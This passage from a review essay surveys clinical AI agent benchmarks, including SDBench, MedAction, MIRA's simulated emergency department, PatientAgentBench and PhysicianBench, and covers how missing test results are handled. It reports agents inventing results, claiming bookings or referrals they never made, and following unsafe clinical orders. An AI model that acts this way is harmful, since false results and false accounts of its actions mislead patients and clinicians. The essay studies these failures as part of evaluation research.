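The benefit therefore did not carry over from synthetic cases to real ones, and for GPT-4o-mini it reversed. The one-line warning of 2025 might still work on real records, since it is a different kind of text from a set of governance principles. But Omar and colleagues tested it only on fictional cases, and Sharma's instructions also looked effective on cases of that kind.

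A reminder has also reduced obedience to harmful orders. This failure, which *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* distinguishes from hallucination, is closer to the problem of unauthorised orders. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment that gave 20 models 601 cases each, 100 of them derived from MIMIC-IV. The model received an instruction, in some versions with social pressure, and had to choose between harmful and safe actions. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same work, gives the reminder as "verify or escalate if unsafe".

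The reminder cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall and helped 19 of the 20 models. As in Sharma's experiment, results differed between synthetic cases and those drawn from real records. In about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the answers fell into more than one category, so a model that refuses a dangerous order once may follow it the next time.

Verifying and escalating were already among the answers the models could choose, so the reminder only had to point to them. It might lack that advantage in a hospital, where a clinical agent can escalate only if its software provides a way to do so. Wu and colleagues' simulator did not provide one.

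## 2025 to 2026: how simulated hospitals answer a request for a test that was never done

Like escalation, honestly reporting a missing result depends on the software, which has to show the agent that the result is missing. When an agent orders a test that the case does not contain, the designers of a simulated hospital can have the software refuse the order, reply that no result is available, return a normal value or generate a plausible one. Hager and colleagues' software answered "NA" for laboratory tests in 2024, and later teams have tried other replies. The choice affects how many failures researchers can observe and what an agent learns if they train it there.

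### What a bare "not available" gives away

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents SDBench, a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then sends questions and test orders to a "gatekeeper", a second language model that has the full case file, including the diagnosis. The gatekeeper rejects vague requests, so the agent must order a complete blood count rather than "blood work".

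In pilot runs, physicians and models often requested details that the published case did not contain. At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available". Nori and colleagues dropped this reply because it "implicitly signaled which queries were off-path" and discouraged reasonable alternative investigations.

The reply that no result exists can be a strong clue to the diagnosis. Suppose doctors order a lumbar puncture for 90% of patients who turn out to have meningitis and 20% of those who turn out to have migraine. An agent that considers the two equally likely orders one and learns that no result exists. The probability of that reply is 0.1 if the patient has meningitis and 0.8 if the patient has migraine, so the probability of meningitis falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%, even though no test was done. In a working hospital, someone would perform the lumbar puncture and the agent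 would not get this clue, so its score in the simulation would be too high.

Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) give the opposite reason for the same reply in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, VivaBench, imitates an oral medical examination using about a thousand published case reports. If the agent orders an unusual investigation that the case lacks, the software returns "not available" to prevent "information leakage". They do not explain what would leak, but a made-up scan could easily point towards or away from the diagnosis. Both worries are reasonable, because an agent can infer something about the original doctors from an empty reply and something false about the patient from an invented one.

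In *MedAction*, the software reports that a test that was never done is unavailable "due to equipment maintenance or lack of specialized personnel". With this explanation, the missing result should give no clue to the patient's disease, because a broken scanner has nothing to do with it. But the prompt also advises turning to other diagnoses when a key test is unavailable. That advice makes sense only if the test's absence reflects the original doctors' judgement, which contradicts the explanation.

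The researchers behind *MedAction* later trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many courses of action and the software rewards the successful ones. Besides a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis, the agent received a smaller one for its choice of tests:

reward = (documented tests ordered that did not worsen the diagnosis) ÷ (all tests either ordered or documented), up to a maximum of 0.4.

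The researchers note that a test missing from the case report earns no credit but brings no explicit penalty. However, ordering one increases the denominator of the agent's score. If a report documents five tests and the agent orders two of them, it earns 2/5, or 0.40. If it also orders a sensible test that the report omits, it earns 2/6, or 0.33. The difference is small compared with the reward for a correct diagnosis, but it favours the tests that the original doctors did and recorded. The researchers acknowledge that case reports leave out many appropriate routine tests.

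### Normal values, fixed values and generated results

Chiu and colleagues use a different rule for standard blood tests. If the case does not mention a value, the software returns a normal one with its reference range. This is probably right most of the time, since doctors writing up a case tend to leave out unremarkable results. But if a doctor left out a low potassium because it was irrelevant to the case, the agent receives a false normal result. Sethi and colleagues would call this fabrication if an agent did it. Here the simulator supplies the false value and the agent repeats it, so a program that compares the agent's answer with the data it received would not detect the error.

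*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several rules for handling missing data. Clinicians wrote the benchmark's 333 tasks, in which an agent questions a simulated patient, uses clinical tools and records a diagnosis. If the agent looks up a laboratory result that the case lacks, it may receive "not_available". If it orders the test and then retrieves its orders through a general-purpose tool, it can receive a result labelled as mocked. The benchmark fills in missing vital signs, such as blood pressure, with fixed values, and some empty history, medication and allergy fields with default entries.

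An agent can therefore get different answers about the same missing information depending on the tool it uses. The mocked result is the safest of the invented answers because an agent that reads its label can disregard it. Fang and colleagues do not mention a label on the fixed vital signs or default entries. Without one, an agent cannot distinguish a default allergy entry from something the patient said. Two of the software's 132 stored replies for named studies, such as electromyography, give a more informative refusal by stating that the study is not indicated.

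Nori and colleagues replaced "Not Available" with generated findings. When an agent orders tests that are not in the published case, the gatekeeper writes results that fit the rest of the file, "with no indication that they are synthetic". Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and synthetic, for clues to the diagnosis and other improper content. They flagged eight and, after discussion, judged that none had revealed the diagnosis. The review makes obvious leaks unlikely, but it cannot establish that the tests would have produced those results, because nobody ran them. The gatekeeper also has the diagnosis when it writes each result, so many small findings could slightly favour the correct diagnosis without any one of them looking suspicious.

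Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a model called DiagGym specifically to generate test results. It was meant to supply the results missing from a replayed case when an agent orders tests that the original doctors didn't. DiagGym learned from 114,239 patient records in MIMIC-IV and predicts the text of each result from the patient's history, the final diagnosis and any earlier results. Three physicians rated a sample of 100 cases. Most of them judged the generated results coherent in 95% of cases, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-v3, a general model almost a hundred times larger.

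However, Qiu and colleagues could compare generated values with real ones only for patients who had the test, whereas the generator is needed for patients who did not. Doctors order troponin when they suspect heart damage, so the troponin values in the training records come from patients who were more likely than untested patients to have a raised one. DiagGym may therefore generate abnormal values too often for patients whose doctors saw no reason to order the test. The history and diagnosis in its input should correct much of this bias, but the records can't show how much.

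### Effects on the measured failure rate

If an agent places ten orders and the case contains results for only four, 60% of the orders fail in a simulator that returns "not available". None fail in a simulator that generates the missing results, although the agent behaves the same way in both.

| Reply to an order outside the case | Where | How the order appears in the results | What an agent trained there might learn |
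|---|---|---|---|
| "Not available" | *MedAction*; Chiu and colleagues, for unusual tests | A failed request | Which tests the original doctors skipped |
| Normal or fixed value | Chiu and colleagues, for standard blood tests; Fang and colleagues, for vital signs | An ordinary result | That whatever it asks for is on file |
| Result labelled as mocked | Fang and colleagues, by one route | A completed tool call | That making the call is enough |
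| Generated result | Nori and colleagues; Qiu and colleagues | An ordinary result | That every order produces a value |

Excessive ordering can still show up in other measures, such as cost in SDBench. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly and spent an average of $7,850 per case, while physicians diagnosed 20% correctly and spent $2,963. In VivaBench, excessive ordering lowers precision, the share of requested information that was relevant to the diagnosis. Chiu and colleagues found that models ordered many basic blood tests that the cases lacked, as well as highly specialised ones such as genetic tests. Many doctors would order the basic tests too, so the low precision partly reflects what case reports omit.

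Fang and colleagues check whether the agent called every required tool but not whether the calls returned anything useful. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks and called all the required tools in 44.1%. An agent that called a required tool, received "not_available" and then invented the result would pass this check. None of these benchmarks counts invented values, so an agent could score highly on any of them while frequently fabricating results.

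### Training where every order produces a value

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned it rewards. If every test order in the simulation produces a value, the agent never needs to report that a result is missing. Training then never rewards it for doing so or penalises it for inventing a result. The agent first encounters a missing result in actual use, where it has only its earlier general training to rely on. That might be enough, since many models can already report that a result is missing, but thousands of practice cases with no gaps could weaken the habit.

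Qiu and colleagues trained their agent, DiagAgent, in such an environment, called DiagGym. Their 14-billion-parameter version diagnosed 62.7% of simulated MIMIC-IV cases correctly, up from 34.9% before training. The same model reached only 47.6% when they trained it to imitate the sequence of tests in real records. Neither kind of training included a missing result, because DiagGym supplied a result for every request and the real sequences contain only tests that doctors performed. The comparison therefore supports letting an agent explore, but does not show how the agent would handle a missing result. The researchers' own tests do not show this either, because they also used DiagGym to answer every request.

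*MedAction* comes closest to testing the argument. The researchers used a language model to reconstruct ideal investigations from case reports, in which every test returned an informative result and led straight to the diagnosis. A model trained only on these examples did no better than the untrained model with a structured prompt. The researchers read its output and found that it had learned the format but easily got stuck when the simulation departed from the ideal path. Adding examples of stronger models working through the simulation, with unavailable tests and inconclusive results, produced better training data.

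This fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of missing results, because the added examples also contained mistaken hypotheses and changes of direction, came from different models and made the data more varied. In a separate comparison, the ideal examples worked better when the researchers mixed in 10% of examples without the fixed format, which suggests that rigid formatting caused part of the problem. The researchers measured diagnostic accuracy and the choice of tests, not whether the model invented results, so a model that "got stuck" may have repeated an order, stopped early or made up a result.

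Fang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,235 successful encounters by stronger models in an environment where some test results are missing. After training, it called all the required tools in 33% of held-out tasks, up from 3%, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 26% to 39%. Because the scoring gives credit for a call regardless of the reply, these gains do not show that the model learned how to handle a "not_available" reply.

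Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same cases. One copy would receive a result for every order, while the other would receive no result for a random tenth of its orders. The researchers would then withhold results from both copies and count how often each one reported the missing result honestly, repeated the order or invented a result. Withholding results at random would also address the objection that led Nori and colleagues to abandon "Not Available". If the software generates results for tests outside the record and withholds some results for tests inside it, the agent cannot use a missing result to work out what the original doctors did. None of these teams has run such an experiment.

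### What missing results cost in accuracy

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's diagnoses depend on each kind of information. They gave Llama 3.3-70B, an open model, 469 cases from three collections of diagnostic questions, first complete and then with one category of information removed. Accuracy fell most without laboratory findings, by 19.8 percentage points. It fell by 16.6 points without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination.

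These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary gap in a hospital record. Question writers include a laboratory value because it helps identify the disease, whereas a test that a doctor never ordered would often have had an unremarkable result. The figures are a better guide to what happens when an important result is late or lost. The experiment also required the model to give a diagnosis in every case, and Wong and colleagues did not report whether it detected the gap or filled it with an invented value.

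The proposed remedy is an agent that asks follow-up questions. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities and chooses the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most. On the 170 cases from one collection, this agent was more accurate than a model that had to answer immediately, by 11.5 points with laboratory findings removed and 23.7 points with imaging removed. An agent that asked questions without this calculation gained 1.7 points over the same baseline with laboratory findings removed and 0.9 points with imaging removed.

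The questions helped because a simulated patient answered them from the clinical record, which still held the information. The agent was therefore recovering hidden results rather than working without results that nobody had.

### When "not measured" is evidence

The missing test is a clue in the lumbar puncture example, and statisticians have long used missing hospital data in the same way. They call missingness informative if knowing which tests doctors ordered improves a prediction even after accounting for all the recorded results. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2026), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, examined whether language models use such clues. They asked models to estimate the risk of death for 500 MIMIC-IV patients in a coronary care unit, using data from the first 48 hours. One version of the prompt left out tests that nobody had done, and another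 listed them as "Not measured".

The estimates were scored by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.693. A simple statistical model improved from 0.579 to 0.518 when it also received a list of the missing tests, so knowing which tests were missing helped predict the outcome. The language models improved little when given the same information.

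| Log-loss (lower is better) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests left out | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Missing tests listed as "Not measured" | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| Listed, and the model asked to consider why | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| Listed, and the model told that absence means stability | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

The models interpreted "not measured" as a sign of stability only when Kobayashi and colleagues told them to "Use the absence of measurements as a protective signal". Given that instruction, one model wrote that missing oxygen saturation and white cell measurements "may reflect clinical stability or lack of active infection". When the researchers just asked the models to consider why tests were missing, the larger ones tended to raise their estimates of risk.

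The explicit instruction to treat missing tests as a sign of lower risk may have improved the score simply by lowering the model's estimates for many patients at once, which helps if the model was too pessimistic. Some evidence against this explanation is that the patients whose estimates improved tended to be the same ones for whom the list of missing tests helped the statistical model.

Whether the inference is sound depends on why the test is missing. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that a missing result adds no information if the decision to test depended only on what was already in the record. For example, if doctors measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in every patient with low blood pressure and in nobody else, a missing lactate shows only that the patient's blood pressure was not low, which is already in the record. But if doctors also order it for patients who look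 grey and clammy, and don't record how those patients look, a missing lactate is evidence that the patient looked well.

So the inference is reasonable when a doctor has examined the patient, could have ordered the test, had time to do so (48 hours in the coronary care data) and would normally have ordered it if worried. It fails if the sample was spoiled, the scanner was broken or the patient arrived ten minutes ago. It also fails, in an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, when a person types only part of a blood test into a chatbot, because the gaps reflect what that person thought worth typing. And it fails for the 58-year-old man with chest pain if the agent is the first to order his troponin, because nobody has decided that he doesn't need the test.

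Clinical agents would weaken the inference further if they took over ordering tests. A missing result would then reflect the agent's earlier choice, and an agent reassured by it would be treating its own omission as a doctor's opinion.

Even a sound inference from the absence of a test is about the patient's risk, not what the result would have been. A doctor may reasonably think that a patient whose lactate was not measured is less likely to die, but writing "lactate normal" in the notes would still be a fabrication.

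### Tests with no stated purpose

How much a missing result matters also depends on why the agent requested the test. *MedAction* found that models frequently order tests with no clear connection to the possible diagnoses they give. This was one of three recurring failures in its review of 222 cases handled by MedGemma, Google's medical model. The others were misjudging new results and losing track of earlier ones. A clinician who did not know which model had ordered each test judged 48.3% of the tests ordered by OpenAI's o3-mini appropriate and 35.8% redundant. For the *MedAction* model, trained on the more varied examples, the figures were 66.5% and 18.4%.

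In the later version, trained by reinforcement learning, 35.1% of tests moved the leading diagnosis closer to the correct one, 4.6% moved it further away, and the remaining 60% left the distance unchanged. Some of the tests that changed nothing may have confirmed a diagnosis that was already right, but the researchers also see a continuing weakness in how the agent interprets results. During development, the agent tended to order the same common panels for every patient until the researchers adjusted the training to keep its choices varied.

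Tests ordered without a reason are probably more likely to be missing from the patient's record, since the original doctors had no reason to order them either. They therefore raise the rate of unavailable orders in a simulator that reports gaps, and go unnoticed in one that fills them. The missing result is also harder to handle, because an agent that ordered a troponin out of habit, rather than to tell a heart attack from a strained muscle, cannot explain which question remains open.

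The calculation that Wong and colleagues use to choose questions could also account for missing results. When two diagnoses are equally likely, a test that would settle which is correct provides one bit of information. If there is a 30% chance that no result will come back, and its absence would reveal nothing, the expected information from ordering the test falls to 0.7 bits. An agent that made this adjustment would prefer a slightly less decisive test that provides 0.8 bits and that the laboratory is certain to complete.

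## 2026: agents that order tests inside a record system

In most of the simulated hospitals described so far, a test order only requests information and doesn't change the record. In 2026 more teams tested agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of a hospital record system in which an order creates an entry. Researchers can then check an agent's claims about its actions against the record.

In June 2026 *Nature* published papers on two clinical systems, both described in Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Google's AMIE talks with a patient over several visits and proposes a management plan in line with clinical guidelines. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), from a team in Dresden, also places orders. If MIRA is wrong about a test result, the mistake can lead directly to a prescription or an operation.

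### MIRA's emergency department

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Kather and colleagues (2026) built a simulated emergency department from 574 MIMIC-IV cases. The patients had appendicitis (148), cholecystitis (129), pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs; 90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23). The agent, MIRA, runs on a model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family. It starts with the patient's main complaint, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and reads the results. It can then prescribe drugs, book procedures and admit the patient.

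*AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, from the team's institute, EKFZ for Digital Health, reports that MIRA has eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions. Nearly all of those actions are procedures, since the procedure catalogue has 85,257 entries. The choice of tests is much smaller: 246 blood tests, 28 urine tests, 176 microbiology tests, and 16 kinds of imaging for 19 parts of the body. To book a procedure, MIRA must search the catalogue, which returns up to ten names, and then request one by its exact name. For drugs, the tool description has fixed lists for the route and the unit of time, but not for the drug's name or dose.

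In 2024, WizardLM made an error when it tried to call a "Surgery" tool that did not exist. MIRA has a working equivalent, so such a call is now legitimate. In the simulation, MIRA and board-certified physicians both treated 37 appendicitis patients who had a procedure on record. MIRA ordered the same or an equivalent procedure for all 37, and the physicians did so for 27. Whether such an order is unauthorised depends entirely on what the designers allow. One of the paper's referees, a surgeon, welcomed an agent that orders drugs and laboratory tests but was more doubtful about procedures, because the surgeon who operates has to be convinced of the need. The team replied that an agent could alert the surgeons on call instead of requesting the operation.

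MIRA ordered procedures less accurately for diseases that seldom need them. In cholecystitis, 93% of the procedures it ordered matched the record, but in pulmonary embolism 7.7% did. The board-certified physicians scored 65% and 4.5%, respectively. A procedure missing from the record may still have been defensible, but an unnecessary procedure can do far more harm than an unnecessary blood test.

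### How MIRA compared with physicians

Ten physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same tools, which they used through a graphical interface. One group consisted of four board-certified physicians with seven to eleven years of experience, and the other of four residents and two specialists. Each group covered all 311 cases, with one physician from the group working on each case.

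Nature Asia reports an accuracy of 87.8% for MIRA and 78.1% for "a panel of six physicians", but the case-by-case results show that the second figure belongs to the four board-certified physicians. MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and those four alone were right in 18, a difference of 30 cases, or 9.6 percentage points. Against the mixed group of six, MIRA alone was right in 64 cases and the group alone in 14, which puts the group's accuracy at about 72%. MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians is statistically significant overall, but not in any single disease after correcting for eight comparisons.

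| On the same 311 cases | MIRA | Board-certified physicians | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis (%) | 87.8 | 78.1 | about 72 |
| Share of the recorded blood tests ordered (median, %) | 50 | 29 | 33 |
| Blood tests ordered that were not in the record (median, per 100 recorded) | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of blood test orders with no result (estimated from the two rows above, %) | 21 | 24 | 20 |
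| Medication entries that duplicated another (%) | 4.6 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The third row probably gives the number of extra items ordered for every item in the record. Kather and colleagues describe it as the share of ordered items that were not required, "relative to the ground truth", which could also mean that 13% of MIRA's orders were outside the record. But the same measure for imaging has a median of 1.00 for the board-certified physicians, who typically missed none of the recorded scans. If 1.00 were a share of their orders, none of the scans they ordered would have been in the record, and they would have missed all the recorded ones.

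On that reading, a typical patient had about 36 recorded blood tests. MIRA ordered 18 of them and about five tests with no recorded result, and a board-certified physician ordered ten of them and about three with no recorded result. So more than a fifth of MIRA's blood test orders had no result, and the physicians' share was similar. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different patients, but they suggest that careful clinicians normally order some tests the original doctors skipped, and that a low rate of unavailable orders is a poor target for an agent.

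The experiment also partly fills a gap left by Hager and colleagues' 2024 study, in which doctors received all the information at once. In the new experiment, physicians had to request each result and sometimes received none, and the more experienced group was wrong in more than a fifth of cases. Another physician, who had all the initial information for 90 of the cases, agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. Kather and colleagues do not state whether this physician already knew that diagnosis, so the comparison may exaggerate how much accuracy doctors lose when they have to gather the data.

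### What MIRA received when a test had no result

If MIRA orders a test that nobody performed, the software returns "N/A" or a message that the examination could not be performed. In one example, MIRA orders a long list of blood tests for a patient with a cough, a fever and shortness of breath. Most come back as a number, such as a potassium of 4.2, with its normal range. Albumin, D-dimer and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) come back as "N/A". The missing values are clearly marked but easy to overlook among some thirty others.

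The prompts include rules on substitute tests and repeated orders, two of the behaviours that a missing result can cause. MIRA regularly calls a planning tool, which is instructed to use a CT scan if ultrasound is unavailable, to identify missing data, and not to suggest again what MIRA has already done. Neither the planner's prompt nor MIRA's own prompt has a rule on how to report a missing result to the patient or in the final diagnosis.

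Kather and colleagues' 52 supplementary tables cover diagnoses, test selection, prescriptions, guideline adherence and the reliability of the simulated patient, but they do not include a count of invented findings. At three to five unanswered blood tests per patient, MIRA received roughly 900 to 1,600 replies of "N/A" in the 311 shared cases, and it could have invented a result after any of them. Somebody with the transcripts could check whether MIRA reported each missing result, ignored it or invented a value.

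The closest available figures concern drugs rather than tests. MIRA had to list the drugs each patient took at home. After a physician set aside the drugs that MIRA had started on purpose, 99.6% of its 1,261 entries matched the record, leaving about five drugs that the record did not contain. This is good evidence that MIRA rarely invents a drug when the simulated patient can supply the list, but weaker evidence about what it does when the answer is missing.

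MIRA handled missing doses and frequencies in different ways. In one long list, it honestly reported a gap by recording a drug as "2.5 mg and 5 mg (frequency to be confirmed)". It left other fields blank. But Kather and colleagues explain that where the record lacked a dose or frequency, the agent had to "propose appropriate values autonomously". About 12% of home prescriptions did not fully match the record, and the researchers do not say how many of these mismatches were values the agent had proposed. A proposed dose is a useful draft if the agent labels it as a proposal, but without a label, a nurse would mistake it for the dose the patient takes at home.

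The simulation itself also fills gaps in the patient's answers. The software marks a missing test as missing, but the simulated patient is instructed to deny any symptom that the clinical history does not mention. If the original doctor never asked about a swollen leg, or did not write down the answer, the simulated patient tells MIRA that the leg is fine. A swollen leg can be the first sign of a clot that later travels to the lungs, so a false denial could matter.

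The researchers' validation could not detect this problem. A physician found more than 99% of the simulated patient's answers consistent with the documented history, but the written rules for this check count the denial of a symptom as consistent when the history does not mention it. MIRA and the physicians received the same denials, so the comparison between them remains fair. However, a record of MIRA's reasoning could contain false negative findings repeated from the simulated patient's answers.

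### The referees' objections

In the published referee reports, which call the system by its earlier name, AIDOC, one referee considered the "N/A" reply unrealistic and proposed that a clinician play the record system, adding delays and supplying results for tests that nobody had done. The team called "N/A" a safety measure. It argued that a model that generates results would have to account for all of a patient's drugs and diseases, and one patient took 26 drugs. It also argued that "N/A" resembles what doctors face when a laboratory machine is down or a blood sample is spoiled.

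The first half of this reply is stronger than the second, because nobody can verify a generated result, whether it comes from a model or from a clinician simulating laboratory results. But a test is usually missing from MIMIC-IV because a doctor saw no need for it, so "N/A" can still hint at the diagnosis, as it did in Nori and colleagues' simulator.

Another referee objected that missing data define emergency medicine and that the team had removed the cases that showed this. Two physicians had reviewed 600 candidate cases and excluded 26 that lacked crucial evidence: 15 of cholecystitis, six of pneumonia, three of urinary tract infection, and one each of pancreatitis and appendicitis. In some of the pneumonia cases, the patient had arrived with a chest X-ray from another hospital, which the treating doctors could see but the database did not contain. Kather and colleagues replied that neither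 MIRA nor a physician could meet the diagnostic criteria without that evidence, so scores on those cases would reflect gaps in the database rather than diagnostic skill.

That is a fair reason to leave the cases out of an accuracy comparison, but in these cases the right final answer is that the diagnosis cannot be confirmed without the X-ray. The first referee had suggested running the agent on a sample of excluded cases to see how it failed, but the team did not do so. The remaining cases all have a diagnosis that the agent is supposed to reach, so an agent loses no accuracy by always committing to an answer. For pancreatic cancer, the team instead filled a similar gap by writing summaries of outside scans and biopsies for MIRA to look up.

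The surgeon among the referees thought that confining a model to fixed lists of permitted actions reduces hallucination, and the team agreed that it does so "substantially", but neither gave a figure. The lists should prevent a model from ordering a test that does not exist, but the model can still invent a result for a listed test such as D-dimer. If it receives "N/A", it can still write in its reasoning that the D-dimer was normal.

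Two of the referees' objections concern excessive orders. One referee wrote that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is "just expensive". The team answered that MIRA ordered only about half of the blood tests that the Boston doctors had, and no more imaging than the physicians. It added that everyone had to select each blood test separately, whereas hospitals sell them in panels, so the difference of seven tests per patient amounts to a slightly broader panel. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since the planner's instructions call for a comprehensive list of laboratory values. The other objection was that the original scores did not penalise unnecessary procedures, and the team responded by adding the precision figures.

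The first referee also doubted the scoring, because GPT-4o judged some of the results and might favour answers written in its own style. The team had a board-certified physician repeat a sample of the judgements. For diagnoses, the physician agreed with GPT-4o in 96.5% of cases, and the disagreements did not favour MIRA. The referee also noted that GPT-4o's training data might have included MIMIC-IV. The team thought this unlikely, because users of the dataset must register and sign an agreement, but accepted that MIRA's reported accuracy may be an upper bound.

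The team's reply to a referee who asked how MIRA copes with difficult patients is less convincing. The team reran 80 cases with six variations of the simulated patient and reported no loss of performance, but accuracy was lower in all six. It fell from 94% to 86% when the patient insisted on being healthy, and to 89% when the patient spoke only German. None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only 80 cases, the test could easily miss a real drop of five points, and it is hard to dismiss a drop in all six variations as chance.

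All the original patients had needed admission, so two referees asked whether MIRA could also send people home. The team wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism to test this. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who did not. The team concludes in the paper's abstract that prospective studies in real hospitals are still needed to establish how safe such a system is.

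### Actions that agents claim but never take

MIRA's evaluation measured the orders that MIRA placed. Two other benchmarks also reveal orders and bookings that exist only in an agent's text.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that serve patients rather than doctors. The Amazon team ran ten models from four families on the same 1,200 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated patient with a synthetic medical record asks for help, and the agent can use 15 tools to manage appointments, prescriptions, telehealth visits and the patient's profile. A panel of language models scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using 102 criteria. Clinicians scored some of the same conversations, and 79% to 93% of their scores were within one point of the panel's.

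The weakest models often failed on safety and on the accuracy of their actions, partly because they reported actions they had not taken. An agent might tell a patient that it has booked an appointment without calling the booking tool, and the patient may then wait for a visit that nobody has scheduled. The strongest models failed on only 1% to 3% of cases, because they relied on tool outputs without verifying them or left out crisis contacts in an emergency.

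The strongest models had more trouble deciding whether to act. On triage, the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care, pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. A typical failure was to carry out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. Vatanparvar and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical agents that both make correct tool calls and would score equally if only those calls were checked. One books an appointment straight away, while the other first asks about the symptoms, notices a possible drug interaction and arranges an urgent telehealth visit.

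*PhysicianBench* is closer to hospital work. Liu and colleagues adapted its 100 tasks from real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists in 21 fields. Each task runs on its own record server, loaded with a de-identified and slightly altered patient record from Stanford. The agent has to find the relevant data, make a clinical judgement, place orders and write a note.

The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. To check an order, a program searches the server afterwards for an entry with the right drug, dose and frequency, so an agent that only writes that it has ordered a scan gets no credit at that checkpoint. To check a calculated score, such as a patient's risk of stroke, software works out the correct value from the record and compares it with the one in the agent's note. A language model grades the reasoning and the rest of the note against a rubric.

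GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 32%, Claude Opus 4.7 29%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 19%. Developers have released stronger models since, so 46% probably understates what agents can do now. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks on all three of its runs. If every task had the same 46% chance of success on each run, that figure would be only about 10%. The model must therefore complete some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, so a hospital could not tell from a single trial whether the model was reliable on a given task.

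When the two strongest models fail to act, they usually write an order in the note but never create it in the record. This resembles the fabricated actions of the weakest models in *PatientAgentBench*, but it is not always fabrication. "Refer to cardiology" in a plan is a recommendation, and it counts as a failure only because the task required the agent to create the referral. Writing "Referral to cardiology placed" when no referral exists is a false statement. The program that searches the server finds no referral in either case. The result for the patient may also be the same, since a colleague who reads either note could assume that the referral is on its way.

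### Whether stronger models fabricate less

*PatientAgentBench* is the best evidence here that fabrication declines as models improve. All ten models used the same software and faced the same scenarios, and fabricated actions were a problem among the weakest models. Some earlier results also suggest this trend. Larger models made far fewer malformed requests in Schwethelm and colleagues' test and accepted less false content in Omar and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

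Claiming an action that never took place is a different problem from inventing a test result. An agent that falsely says it has booked an appointment could have booked it with a tool call, so such false claims become rarer as models use tools more reliably. But no tool call will give an agent a missing troponin result. The agent has to leave the question open, and skill with tools does not guarantee that it will. *PatientAgentBench* cannot show whether stronger models do this better, because none of its four groups of tools is for ordering laboratory tests.

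Newer models have also not consistently done better on measures of related failures. When given no warning, GPT-5 built on planted false details more often than the older GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 completed fewer of Liu and colleagues' tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference was only three tasks in a hundred and could easily be due to chance. The MIRA experiment adds little to this comparison because it used one family of models and did not count fabrications.

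At a failure rate of 1% to 3%, an agent that held 10,000 conversations a day would still fail in 100 to 300 of them, and staff might stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The errors that remain in the strongest models may also be harder to catch. If an agent claims to have booked an appointment without calling the booking tool, a program can detect this by comparing the claim with the log of tool calls. If the tool wrongly confirms a booking and the agent repeats the confirmation, the claim matches the log, and only a check of the appointment book would show that the patient has no appointment.

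## 2026: why a missing value becomes a made-up one

Nobody has counted how often MIRA made up a result after an "N/A" reply. In September 2026, Sethi and colleagues published an experiment that measures this kind of failure directly, though with a different model and mostly outside medicine. They made every lookup fail and varied both how it failed and what the prompt told the model, so their results also help explain why models fabricate.

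### A lookup that cannot succeed

The benchmark contains 1,024 questions about 16 fictional record systems in areas such as banking, flights, stock control and medical results. The answer to each question is one exact value that only a tool can supply. For example, one answer is a patient's latest level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Because the patient does not exist, the model cannot have learned the answer in training.

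The main model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, must call the tool on its first turn. It may call it again on the next two turns, and after that it can only write an answer. Every call returns the same unusable reply.

There are eight types of reply, all equally common. Two are signalled failures, a server error and a timeout, which carry an error status. The other six are unsignalled, with an "ok" status but a value that is missing, garbled, out of date or hidden.

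Suppose the tool responds to the haemoglobin question with the status "ok" and the value "#Zx!!". Saying that the service returned an unreadable value would be an honest report. Claiming to have no permission to view blood results would be an unfaithful refusal, because the tool's description includes those results. "The haemoglobin appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" is a hedged answer. "The haemoglobin is 13.2" is a fabrication, and so is "The haemoglobin is #Zx!!", because it presents the garbled text as a result without a warning.

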